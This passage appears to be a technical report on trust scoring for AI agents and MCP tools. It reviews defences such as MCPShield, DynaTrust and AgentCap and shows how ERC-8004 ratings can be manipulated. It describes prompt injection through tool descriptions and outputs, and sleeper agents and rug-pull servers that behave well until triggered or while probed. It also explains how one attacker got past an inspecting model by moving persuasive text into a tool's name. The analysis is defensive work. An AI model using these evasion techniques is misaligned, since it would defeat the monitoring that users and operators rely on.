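A designer can store separate results for the code, the definitions and the running behaviour, each with one of three values: problem found, nothing found, or not examined. The record also needs to name the method. For example, Schipper's keyword check raised no permission flag on 82% of the servers whose tools it had captured, which means only that the tools' text did not contain the keywords.

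A genuine "nothing found" may also be very weak evidence that a server is safe. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested scanners on 120 malicious servers built for the purpose, ten for each of 12 types of attack. One well-known scanner, mcp-scan, detected four. If 1% of all servers are malicious and mcp-scan never raises a false alarm, a clean result at that detection rate lowers the probability that a server is malicious from 1% to 0.97%. The scanner may well have improved since 2025, and real attackers don't use the 12 types equally often. But anyone who wants to raise a score after a clean scan should first find out what share of malicious servers the scanner detects.

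### MCPShield

MCPShield is designed to collect the evidence about a server that a scan leaves out. It runs alongside the agent, testing the server before use, watching it during use and reviewing its record afterwards. A language model makes most of the judgements.

1. Before the agent uses a server, the model writes made-up calls for each tool, four by default. They fit the tool's input format and contain no real user data. MCPShield sends them to the server, and the model judges each result separately. It marks a result "deny" if the output contains instructions aimed at the agent or does not fit the tool's definition.
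2. MCPShield rejects the server if too many results fail. Otherwise the model looks at the definitions and all the results together and decides whether to trust the server.
3. During real use, the tool runs inside a guard that permits only certain files and internet addresses. The guard blocks everything else and records what the tool does, so it captures the trace τ that a normal call hides. A forbidden action ends in rejection. If all actions were within the rules, the model may still find them suspicious, for example because the tool read a sensitive file it did not need.
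4. The first five calls form a baseline. After that, the model compares recent calls with the baseline every three calls and rates the change from 1 to 5, with a default threshold of 4. Its instructions state that change alone is not malicious. A high rating requires behaviour that conflicts with the definition or has risky side effects.

The test in step 2 uses the share of probes that failed:

S_deny = (number of "deny" results) / (number of probes)

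The default limit is 0.5. Suppose a server has ten tools and one of them is harmful. With four probes per tool, the harmful tool can produce at most four failures in 40 probes, so S_deny is at most 0.1 and the server passes this test. The harmful tool then has to be caught in the model's overall review. A designer could avoid this weakness by calculating the share of failed probes for each tool and using the highest.

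Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield on 76 malicious servers from six collections of attacks, with six language models. They measured the attack success rate (the share of malicious servers that caused harm) and subtracted it from 100% to get a defence rate. They also ran MCPShield on benign servers five times per model to see how often it rejected them. The table averages their results across the six collections.

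| Model | Defence rate without MCPShield | Defence rate with MCPShield | Honest servers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.5% | 90.7% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.9% | 98.1% | 3.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.8% | 93.8% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.3% | 99.6% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 13.9% | 91.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.8% | 98.1% | 29.4% |
| All six | 10.05% | 95.30% | 11.6% |

MCPShield greatly improves defence for every model, but with Qwen3-235B it also rejected more than a quarter of the honest servers. Zhou and colleagues describe false rejections as low and argue that MCPShield does not succeed by refusing too much, which is fair for three of the models. Most of the published percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that the test used only about 17 honest servers, so even the low rates are uncertain.

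False rejections matter more in a real marketplace, where honest servers far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 servers, ten of them malicious. At the rates in the table, MCPShield with Gemini 3 Flash would stop nearly all ten and reject about 32 honest servers. With Qwen3-235B, it would reject about 291 honest servers. Users could manage 32 false rejections if a person reviewed them, but 291 would probably lead users to switch MCPShield off.

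Testing a server before use is not enough. The probes alone caught most of the malicious servers in most of the attack collections, but only about 25% on average in rug pulls, where a server changes its behaviour after the first calls. The guard caught another 47% of these, and the periodic review about 18%. The review added almost nothing against the other attacks, so its value depends on how often rug pulls occur.

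The probes use roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a normal call. This is a large overhead for a server that the agent uses once, but spread over 1,000 calls, even the upper figure adds only about 10% per call. Probes can also have effects outside the test. For example, a made-up call to an email tool may send a real email, so the administrator should supply a test address.

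MCPShield has two weaknesses that matter for Mara's firm. First, the study assumes that the server runs locally, where the guard can watch it. This is true of the invoice tool inside the firm but not of the remote email server. The firm could still probe that server and compare its outputs over time, but would never see the trace. Second, the probes include a marker that identifies them as mock calls, so if a server can read this marker, it can behave well for the test and badly afterwards. Zhou and colleagues name remote servers and attackers who adapt to the defence as areas for further work.

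### AgentTrust

AgentTrust, which covers agents but not tools, tests whether an agent keeps to the job it advertises. It generates three types of question from the card on which the agent describes its skills. In-scope questions are requests for the advertised service. Out-of-scope questions are requests for something unrelated, which the agent should refuse. Near-miss questions sound like the agent's job but fall outside it. In Red Hat's example, an agent that reports current weather is asked how much snow fell in Boston last winter.

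A language model rates each answer from 0 to 1 for how well the agent kept to its scope. If the tester can see inside the agent, AgentTrust also checks its record of tool calls. It learns which tools the agent normally uses from the in-scope questions, and a language model judges whether each of those tools matches an advertised skill. The record can then lower the rating of an answer:

- If the agent used one of its declared tools on a request it should have refused, AgentTrust halves the rating.
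- If the agent answered from the model's memory when it normally looks the answer up, the rating becomes zero. A weather agent that describes Tokyo's general climate without checking the weather would fail in this way.
- If the agent used a tool that matches none of its advertised skills, the rating becomes zero, and so does the agent's entire trust score.

For example, the tester might ask the translation agent that Mara's agent hires to translate a reminder into Spanish, book a meeting, and say whether the reminder complies with Spanish law. The answers might earn 0.9, 1.0 and 0.6. If the record shows that the agent used its declared glossary tool on the legal question, AgentTrust halves the 0.6 to 0.3, and the plain average of the three scores is 0.73. If the agent had instead opened an undeclared customer database before politely refusing to book the meeting, its trust score would be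 zero.

Mara's firm can see only the answers, because the agent belongs to an outside vendor. The plain average of the answers is 0.83 with or without the database. The firm could ask the vendor for the record of tool calls, but it would then be relying on evidence from the party it wants to check. An independent auditor with access to the agent could run the full test and sign the result.

Red Hat reports that violations cluster around near-miss questions, which share vocabulary with the agent's real work. This is useful to anyone writing tests, because questions that an agent easily refuses reveal little. Red Hat gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the evidence that AgentTrust works is much weaker than for MCPShield. The evidence also covers only single questions, not long conversations in which an agent may gradually leave its scope. Red Hat warns that the judging model may share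 the tested agent's blind spots, and that an agent could learn to write answers the judging model rates highly.

The rule that one undeclared tool reduces the whole score to zero suits a test of honesty, because good answers elsewhere do not excuse a hidden database search. But it also makes the score very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly calls a legitimate tool undeclared 2% of the time, an honest agent with ten tools has an 18% chance of a zero, assuming the errors are independent. A tester should have a person confirm any violation before publishing the score.

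## Calculating the score

Mara's firm has a log of its calls to the email server, a scan of the server's public code and the results of a few probes. Somebody has to choose a formula to turn this evidence into a score. If the evidence is a series of good and bad outcomes, as in a call log, a short formula from probability theory covers most of the calculation. Different kinds of evidence, such as a scan result and a publisher's identity, are harder to combine, because a poorly chosen formula can give a dangerous tool a passing score when its good points outweigh the danger.

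### The Beta score

The Beta score divides the weighted good outcomes by all weighted outcomes, starting from a prior, the scorer's belief before seeing any evidence. Jøsang and Ismail proposed the method in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) explains that it estimates a seller's reputation from ratings of 1 and 0. The same calculation works for a tool that succeeds or fails.

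Let *p* be the unknown probability that the server's next call goes well.

1. Before any calls, the scorer describes its belief about *p* with a Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). Its density is proportional to *p*^(α−1) × (1−*p*)^(β−1). If α and β are both 1, every value of *p* is equally likely.
2. The log then shows *g* good outcomes and *b* bad ones. If *p* stays the same and the calls are independent, the probability of this record is proportional to *p*^*g* × (1−*p*)^*b*.
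3. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions. The result is proportional to *p*^(α+*g*−1) × (1−*p*)^(β+*b*−1), which is another Beta distribution with *g* added to α and *b* added to β.

The score is the mean of this distribution:

score = (α + *g*) / (α + β + *g* + *b*)

With the flat Beta(1, 1) prior, this becomes (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2). The email server starts at 1/2. One good call raises its score to 2/3, a second raises it to 3/4, and a failure on the third call lowers it to 3/5. The scorer needs to store only two running totals. It can also give some outcomes more weight than others, such as by adding 5 to the bad total when the server sends a debt letter to the wrong customer and 1 when a newsletter arrives late.

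Real tools often break the assumptions in step 2. A new release can change *p*, so scorers either restart the count or multiply old evidence by a forgetting factor, a number below 1. Calls are not independent either. A server that is down for an hour may fail 50 times for one reason, and counting these as 50 separate failures overstates the evidence. The formula also depends on somebody classifying the outcomes correctly, which they cannot do from a call log if the server secretly copies messages.

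### Nine good calls in ten, and 900 in 1,000

Two email servers have each handled 90% of their calls well, one over ten calls and the other over 1,000. The Beta distribution gives a measure of how much more is known about the second. Writing α and β for the updated totals, its variance is

αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1))

The variance shrinks as evidence accumulates. With the flat prior, the two servers compare as follows:

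| Record | Beta score | Standard deviation | 95% range for *p* | Chance that *p* is below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 good of 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.59 to 0.98 | 32% |
| 900 good of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.88 to 0.92 | Almost none |

If Mara's firm requires a success rate of at least 0.8, it can rely on the second server, but there is a one-in-three chance that the first falls short.

The score alone does not always show this difference. A server with four good calls out of four scores 0.83, and so does one with 499 out of 598. A designer should keep the totals or the range as well as the score. For a job that Mara can easily repeat, the firm can use the score. For debt letters, it should use the lower end of the range, which a new server can raise only by doing more work. To be 95% sure that a server succeeds at least 95% of the time, the firm needs 58 good calls without a failure, or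 298 for a success rate of at least 99%.

Subjective logic, a related method, adds a separate uncertainty component to the score, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes in its review of reputation systems. In the usual version, belief is *g*/(*g*+*b*+2), disbelief is *b*/(*g*+*b*+2), and uncertainty is the remainder, 2/(*g*+*b*+2). Uncertainty is 0.17 for the server with ten calls and 0.002 for the one with 1,000. A host could ask Mara to confirm any important call until uncertainty falls to 0.05, which would take 38 calls.

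When there is little evidence, the prior largely determines the score. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(10, 10) both start a newcomer at 0.5, but after ten good calls the first gives 0.92 and the second 0.67. A marketplace where 95% of calls succeed might start newcomers at Beta(19, 1), or 0.95. That would be a fair forecast for an honest newcomer, but it would encourage whitewashing. The same review describes an older system, Sporas, that starts newcomers at the lowest possible reputation to discourage whitewashing.

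### DynaTrust

The plain Beta score treats one bad outcome as the mirror image of one good outcome. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, argue that trust should be slow to build and quick to lose. They designed DynaTrust for teams of agents that may include a sleeper agent, which behaves well until a particular trigger makes it turn harmful. Each agent has its own Beta score, which changes as the agents send one another instructions:

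1. A small language model, the Fast Auditor, screens each instruction. If it is clearly harmless, it goes through.
2. Otherwise DynaTrust forms a jury of other agents whose roles suit the subject and whose trust scores are high enough. Each juror estimates the risk from 0 to 1 and states its confidence. An estimate above 0.85 counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful.
3. DynaTrust weights each vote by the juror's trust score times its confidence. The combined risk is the weight of the "harmful" votes divided by the weight of all votes, and it determines whether the instruction passes.
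4. The sender's totals change. A safe instruction adds ω to α, and an unsafe one adds ω × Ψ to β. The context weight ω is at least 1 and rises for critical tasks, while the penalty factor Ψ is much greater than 1.
5. If α/(α + β) falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts the agent off and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but none of its memory.

In an example jury, a security reviewer with a trust score of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.9 votes "harmful", while a tester (0.8 and 0.5) and a programmer (0.6 and 0.5) vote "safe". Multiplying trust by confidence gives them weights of 0.855, 0.4 and 0.3, so the combined risk is 0.55, compared with 0.33 if their votes counted equally. This lets a reliable expert outweigh two unsure colleagues. But the jurors report their own confidence, so a malicious juror can gain weight by claiming to be certain. The cut-off also discards information. If all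 three jurors put the risk at 0.84, they all count as voting "safe" and the combined risk is zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group that dominates one subject could get around the jury.

The tests of DynaTrust mixed programming tasks with attacks in a ratio of 5 to 1. The tasks came from HumanEval, a standard set with automatic checks, and the attacks were based on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The tests used four frameworks for building teams of agents (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev), each with five language models. Defence success is the share of attacks that the defence blocked, excluding those that the language model refused by itself.

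| | Defence success | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

DynaTrust's defence success rate is 2.4 percentage points lower than that of immediate isolation, but it completes almost as many harmless tasks as an undefended team. AgentShield, an earlier defence, blocked 48.7% of attacks on average. Li and colleagues state that DynaTrust stayed above 86% in all cases, but their detailed results include 85.41% for AutoGen with DeepSeek V3. The trust score contributes to this performance. When they switched off trust updates but kept the auditor and jury, defence success fell by 5 to 21 percentage points, depending on the framework and model.

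### Does one violation collapse trust?

Li and colleagues claim that a single malicious action can trigger a rapid collapse of trust. Whether it does depends on the penalty and on how many clean outcomes came before it. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, a context weight of 1 and an illustrative penalty of 20, an agent with 98 clean outcomes has an α of 99 and a β of 1, so its score is 0.99. One violation adds 20 to β and lowers the score to 99/120, or 0.825. After 998 clean outcomes, the same violation lowers the score from 0.999 to 999/1,020, or about 0.98.

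Both agents stay far above the isolation threshold of 0.3. With these numbers, one violation isolates an agent only if it has at most seven clean outcomes behind it. For one violation to isolate the agent with 98 clean outcomes, the penalty would have to exceed 230, and for the agent with 998, 2,330. The claim therefore holds for new agents but not for the established ones that a sleeper agent tries to resemble.

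The paper's case study also shows a slow decline. Li and colleagues followed one sleeper agent that made 20 attacks mixed into 100 turns. Its score dropped visibly at turns 7 and 34 and then partly recovered. It did not fall below 0.3 until turn 69, when it reached 0.226 and DynaTrust replaced the agent. They present this delay as an advantage because it spares agents that make an occasional honest mistake. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but the delay is hard to reconcile with a rapid collapse. The auditor and jury limit the harm because they can still block each harmful instruction while the agent remains in the team.

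DynaTrust does not state its penalty factor, maximum context weight or prior, so nobody can repeat the calculation with its real settings. It says trust starts at 1.0, which no Beta prior with a positive β can produce. It also reports that a search found best values of α = 0.95 and β = 0.25, but does not explain what α and β are. If they are the prior, a new agent would start at 0.79.

A penalty also changes what the score means. As evidence accumulates, the plain Beta score approaches the true success rate *p*, but the penalized score approaches *p* / (*p* + Ψ(1−*p*)), where Ψ is the penalty. With a penalty of 20, an agent that passes 95% of its checks ends up near 0.49. Even an honest agent would settle at about 0.69 if the auditor and jury wrongly flagged 2.2% of its instructions. A host that reads 0.69 as a 69% chance of good behaviour would badly underestimate that agent. Users of a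 penalized score have to set thresholds by testing, and should also keep an unpenalized count if anyone needs a real probability.

### AgentCap's rule

AgentCap takes a different approach in which a long record offers little protection. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a layer between an agent and its tools that decides whether to authorize each call. It keeps one trust score *t* for each agent, starting at 0.8, and updates it after every outcome:

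- After an anomaly, *t* becomes 0.7 × *t*.
- After a normal outcome, *t* becomes *t* + 0.01 × (1 − *t*), which closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1.

Three anomalies in a row lower a new agent's trust score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. By default, the agent loses permission to write data after the second anomaly. After the third, it loses all its permissions and goes into a sandbox.

The next table compares this rule with a Beta score that uses the illustrative penalty of 20. It assumes that the bad outcomes are consecutive and applies a limit of 0.3 to both.

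| Clean outcomes before | Beta score after one bad outcome | Bad outcomes to fall below 0.3 | AgentCap score after one bad outcome | Bad outcomes to fall below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 98 | 0.825 | 12 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 998 | 0.98 | 117 | 0.70 | 4 |

AgentCap cuts off an agent after at most four anomalies in a row, because the agent's score cannot exceed 1 and each anomaly removes 30% of it. The Beta score keeps track of the amount of past evidence, so it can distinguish nine successful calls in ten from 900 in 1,000, but new failures also lower it less when the history is long. AgentCap's single number includes no measure of uncertainty. The Beta score is better for deciding how reliable a tool is, while AgentCap's rule is better for cutting off an agent that has just started to misbehave.

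The rule can penalize honest agents, however. AgentCap counts every refused call as an anomaly, and it sometimes refuses legitimate ones. In tests without attacks, it reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. If 5% of an honest agent's outcomes were anomalies, its score would average about 0.39, and one more anomaly from there would put it in the sandbox. A designer could avoid this by counting a refused call as an anomaly only when the agent repeats the call or when the call was plainly dangerous.

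Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 configurations, changing one setting at a time:

| Setting | Values tested | Anomalies before the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trust lost per anomaly | 0.1 to 0.7 | 10 falling to 1 |
| Recovery per normal outcome | 0.005 to 0.05 | 3 |
| Threshold for losing some permissions | 0.4 to 0.7 | 3 |
| Threshold for the sandbox | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Starting trust | 0.6 to 1.0 | 2 rising to 4 |

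In every configuration, repeated anomalies put the agent in the sandbox, and AgentCap still authorized the one legitimate request in the trial. These results provide little evidence about real agents, because anyone can calculate the anomaly counts from the update rule, and one legitimate request per trial cannot show how often the rule would punish honest agents over weeks of use. The sweep is still useful for choosing settings. It shows that the loss per anomaly matters most and that the recovery rate does not affect how quickly AgentCap contains an agent under steady attack.

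AgentCap also reduced successful attacks in two larger benchmarks, but those tests do not isolate the effect of the trust score. The system also checks where a call's inputs came from and what combination of permissions an agent holds, and these checks can block an attack regardless of the score.

### Scores that combine several signals

A call log covers only the part of a tool's conduct that the caller can observe. To include a scan or a publisher's identity, most designers put each signal on a scale from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, does this in SkillFortify, an open-source tool that analyses skills. It combines four signals:

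| Signal | Weight | Gets 0 if | Gets 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 0.3 | The author is anonymous and the skill unsigned | A verified organization signed it and others can reproduce the build |
| Behaviour | 0.3 | Code analysis finds critical violations | Code analysis finds nothing |
| Community | 0.2 | The skill is new and has no users | Many people use it and nobody has reported problems |
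| History | 0.2 | It has a record of security incidents | Its record is clean |

Suppose the skill that writes Mara's payment reminders gets 0.9 for provenance, 1.0 for behaviour, 0.6 for community and 0.8 for history. Its own score is 0.27 + 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.85.

A skill may depend on other skills, which may have dependencies of their own. SkillFortify collects all of them, counts each one once, and multiplies the skill's own score by the lowest score it finds:

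effective score = own score × lowest score among all dependencies

If the reminder skill uses a formatting skill scored 0.9, which uses a date skill scored 0.5, the reminder skill's effective score is 0.85 × 0.5, or 0.425. Mara is exposed to the date skill's risk even though her colleague never chose that skill. SkillFortify also lowers the score as time passes without an update.

Taking the lowest score ensures that one weak dependency lowers the result, but it doesn't account for the number of dependencies. A skill with 20 dependencies at 0.9 gets the same result as a skill with one. If 0.9 were the probability that each dependency is safe, independently of the others, all 20 would be safe only 12% of the time. The score is too high for skills with many moderately risky dependencies, and a designer who wants to penalize long dependency lists has to do so separately.

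Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit applies a weighted average to agents. As Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* explains, it scores five dimensions on a total scale of 0 to 1,000. Policy compliance and security posture have weights of 0.25 each, output quality has 0.20, and resource efficiency and collaboration with other agents have 0.15 each. Each dimension is a moving average:

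new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × latest signal

Agents start at 500. The toolkit labels them "trusted" from 700 and "verified partner" from 900, and it revokes them below 300.

A completed task sends a signal of 1 to both policy compliance and output quality, but a failed task sends a 0 only to output quality. Microsoft's reason is that an agent may fail a task while following all the rules. If every dimension starts at 0.5, the first success adds 22.5 points and a failure subtracts only 10. DynaTrust's penalty has the opposite effect. The more serious problem is that a completed task counts as evidence of compliance even if nobody checked it.

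The toolkit also lowers the scores of agents that have worked with an offender. In Microsoft's example, an agent loses 50 points for a policy violation, and an agent that has worked with it loses 7.5. This could give early warning of a compromised group, but it also penalizes an honest agent for contact it may not have chosen.

The weights in both systems are judgements. Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify's weights by scoring ten constructed cases with 100 random sets of weights. The standard deviation of a skill's score averaged 13% of its mean, with a stated range of 7% to 17%. The paper also gives at least 25% for skills with mixed signals, which contradicts that range. The test can't show which weights are right, because that would require comparing the scores with what the skills later did.

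### How an average hides a fatal defect

If code analysis finds a critical violation in a skill from a verified publisher with many satisfied users and a clean history, SkillFortify gives the skill 0 for behaviour and 1 for everything else. The resulting score of 0.7 puts it in the "community verified" level, which covers scores from 0.50 up to 0.75. Bhardwaj describes skills at this level as passing basic behavioural analysis, but this one has the lowest possible behaviour score. A behaviour score of just 0.17 would move it to the top level, "formally verified".

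Microsoft's weights allow the same thing. An agent with 0 for security posture and perfect marks elsewhere has 750 points, so it is "trusted". One of the tutorial's sample rules denies write operations to agents below 700, which would not block this agent. If its policy compliance were also 0, it would still have 500 points, well above the threshold for revocation. An agent with a perfect score loses 25 points for a single boundary violation and loses verified partner status only after five in a row. Security violations alone can never bring its score below 750.

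A minimum takes the lowest signal as the score. A veto sets the score to zero, or blocks the tool, when one particular signal falls below a limit, and otherwise leaves the average unchanged. The table applies SkillFortify's weights to three skills, with a veto if the behaviour signal is below 0.5.

| Skill | Average | Minimum | Average with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every signal | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
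| Behaviour 0, all else 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Community 0, all else 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

Averaging does not separate the mediocre skill from the dangerous one. Taking the minimum does, but it also gives 0 to a clean, signed skill whose only fault is having no users yet. The veto scores all three sensibly because it disqualifies a skill for a critical violation but only slightly lowers its score for a lack of users.

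Bhardwaj proves that SkillFortify's score is monotonic, meaning that better evidence on any signal never lowers it. No weight is negative, so raising a signal cannot reduce the sum. This is desirable because signing a skill or fixing a flaw never lowers the skill's score. However, monotonicity is not a reason to prefer an average, since the minimum and the veto are monotonic too. It also does not prevent good signals from cancelling out a fatal one.

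The main argument against vetoes, which also applies to AgentTrust's zero score, is that they turn a false alarm into a rejection. In the DynaTrust study's comparison, isolating an agent after one failed check flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks. A designer should therefore reserve the veto for confirmed findings, such as a recorded transfer of data to an undeclared address. An unconfirmed alert can cap the score until somebody has looked at it.

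Microsoft's toolkit has a separate monitor that quarantines an agent, whatever its score, if it makes more than 100 calls in a minute, fails 20 times in a row or has ten requests refused for lack of permission. The quarantine works much like a veto, but by default it ends after 15 minutes. The monitor catches only conspicuous behaviour. An agent that slowly copies data through a connection it has permission to use, for example, would not trigger any of the three limits.

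The firm could use a Beta score for the reliability of Mara's email server and a veto for its honesty, so that one confirmed breach would block the server no matter how many calls had succeeded.

### WebMCP-Phalanx and scores that are categories

Many people find a category easier to use than a number, but its meaning depends on how the designer defines it. SkillFortify and Microsoft divide a numerical scale into bands, so a skill can reach a band named "formally verified" without passing the check that the name suggests. A designer can instead define each category by the conditions a tool must meet.

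Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, take this second approach to tools on web pages. WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. WebMCP-Phalanx gives each tool one of three labels:

- **Green:** the tool has a verified origin and behaves as it declares. The agent may use it directly.
- **Yellow:** the tool has a verified origin, but it declares that it changes something in its environment. A model first checks its text for hidden instructions.
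- **Red:** the tool has no legitimate origin, or the browser has caught it breaking its declaration. The system isolates or blocks it, and may ask the user.

A tool without a valid origin is labelled red, regardless of its declarations. While a tool runs, the system also checks for undeclared network traffic and changes to the page. If a tool declared as read-only contacts another machine, its label changes to red immediately, but the first transfer may already have taken place.

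The veto has a gap because browsers run a shop's own code and an advertising script the shop has loaded under the same origin, which is roughly the site's address. WebMCP-Phalanx gives a valid credential to any script that registers a tool, including a malicious advertising script. The veto checks that a credential exists, so the malicious script always passes.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect with attacks from such a script, making 80 attempts for each combination of attack and defence. Some attacks put harmful instructions in a tool's description and others in the content a tool returned.

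| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Labels, with fixed rules that strip out text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Labels, with a model that inspects the text | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels alone made practically no difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that the labels slightly helped the attacks on descriptions by marking malicious tools as trusted, but a difference of two in 80 could easily be chance. A label assigned at registration cannot help against attacks in the content a tool returns, because that content does not exist yet at registration. The protection came from a separate model that reads the text and has no permission to call tools.

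The credentials did stop scripts from removing or replacing each other's tools. Every attempt succeeded without credentials, and none succeeded with them. But a credential proves only that a script holds what was issued when the tool was registered. It does not show who wrote the script or how the tool will behave, so it cannot justify a green label by itself.

Lee and colleagues suggest two changes to the standard to close the gap. The browser would record which script registered each tool, and the site would declare which scripts it trusts. They did not test either change, and their prototype uses ordinary page code to imitate features that would have to be built into the browser.

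Attackers can also get past the inspecting model. When Lee and colleagues gave an attacker the inspecting model's instructions and let the attacker see which attempts worked, 15 of 16 blocked descriptions eventually got through, usually after one rewrite. The attacker moved the persuasive part into the tool's name, and the agent called the tool before the inspection had finished. Lee and colleagues recommend holding back every call until the system has checked all the text the agent can see, including the tool's name.

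## Using ratings and download counts from others

If Mara's firm sends three payment reminders a week, it would need about four and a half months to make the 58 clean calls that confirm a success rate of at least 95%, and almost two years to make the 298 that confirm at least 99%. Twenty similar firms that pooled their records could reach 58 calls in a week and 298 in five weeks. They would also be more likely to see rare faults. If the server mishandles one letter in 500, Mara's firm has a 27% chance of encountering the fault within a year, while the twenty firms together are almost certain to encounter it.

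Strangers' ratings can add to a firm's own evidence, but they are useful only under four conditions, which the firm's own log meets without effort. The ratings need a common scale, or their average is meaningless. No single rater should be able to move the score very far. Each rating should come from a real interaction, and manipulating the score should cost more than it earns. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the ratings in ERC-8004, the blockchain registry for agents, and found that they met none of these conditions.

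### ERC-8004 and its ratings

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It lets anyone register an agent and almost anyone rate it, with no company in charge. It defines three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a transferable token that points to a file describing the agent.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings. Each is a number with up to two tags, which the rater can word freely.
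- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had deployed it on the blockchains in the study.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, which came to 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings.

The Reputation Registry doesn't publish an official score. A caller lists the raters it wants to include, and optionally a tag, and the registry returns the plain mean of their ratings. The standard warns that averaging everybody's ratings invites Sybil identities, and it leaves better scoring to other services. The study therefore shows what happens when a caller accepts all the ratings without filtering them, which ERC-8004 does not recommend. It also shows what data a better scoring service would have to work with.

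The ratings have no common scale. Raters used one tag for revenue in dollars, another only for zeros and a third only for ones. Some tags mix scales. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter are 86 or higher, so some raters evidently marked out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent with a perfect 5 out of 5 and a poor 40 out of 100 would average 22.5. For 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05. Raters on the two blockchains may have been judging different qualities, but a buyer could have used an agent's score on one to predict practically nothing about its score on the other.

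One rater can also outweigh everyone else, because the registry accepts ratings up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero.

Raters do not have to show that they have used the agent. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and authorized operators but accepts them from any other account. The share of ratings with neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task was 98.7% on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100.0% on BSC. Some of these raters may still have used the agents, since the evidence is optional and some agents may be free. During the study period, however, only 6.2% of raters on Base had made any payment in the form used by x402, a payment protocol for agents.

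The registration files also cast doubt on the ratings. Only about 16% of agents on Base, or roughly 8,100, declared any service that a client could call, yet 28,592 had ratings. More than 20,000 rated agents therefore declared no such service when the researchers checked. Some may have had a working file earlier, but that is unlikely to explain most of them.

### How many fake ratings move an average

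Limiting ratings to a range such as 0 to 100 stops the single extreme rating. An attacker then has to submit several top ratings. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and the attacker wants to lift the mean to a threshold τ by adding *k* ratings at the maximum, *v*. The new mean is (*nm* + *kv*) / (*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to τ and solving for *k* gives

*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) / (*v* − τ), rounded up

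A tool with two ratings that average 85 needs one more rating of 100 to raise its average to 90 (2 × 5 / 10). A tool with 1,000 ratings that average 60 needs 3,000 more ratings of 100 to reach the same average (1,000 × 30 / 10).

Most real agents are like the easy case. Rated agents averaged 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. A rating costs only the transaction fee, so the median cost of manipulation was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Even the 3,000 ratings needed in the hard case would cost about $8 on Base.

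Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a rating with what agents earn. On Base, agents whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times that cost. The comparison is limited because an agent's past income is not the profit from a fake rating, and the study did not examine whether any buyer lost money. Few people would cheat for a share of 70 cents, but the fee for a rating would be the same if the agent handled $70,000.

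The researchers recommend replacing the plain mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. The table shows how many ratings of 100 an attacker would need to submit to raise an agent's score to 90. The trimmed mean in the table drops the highest 10% and the lowest 10% of ratings.

| Existing ratings | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
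|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ratings of 85 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 ratings of 85 | 500 | 579 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 ratings of 60 | 3,000 | 2,334 | 1,001 |

The median is sometimes easier to move than the plain mean. An attacker can shift it by slightly outnumbering the honest raters, however low the honest ratings are, so in the last row moving the median takes only a third as many fake ratings as moving the mean. Robust averages are better at resisting small attacks, especially attempts to ruin a competitor. If an agent has 1,000 ratings of 95, adding 56 zeros brings its plain mean below 90 and costs about 15 cents on Base. The median and the trimmed mean both stay at 95.

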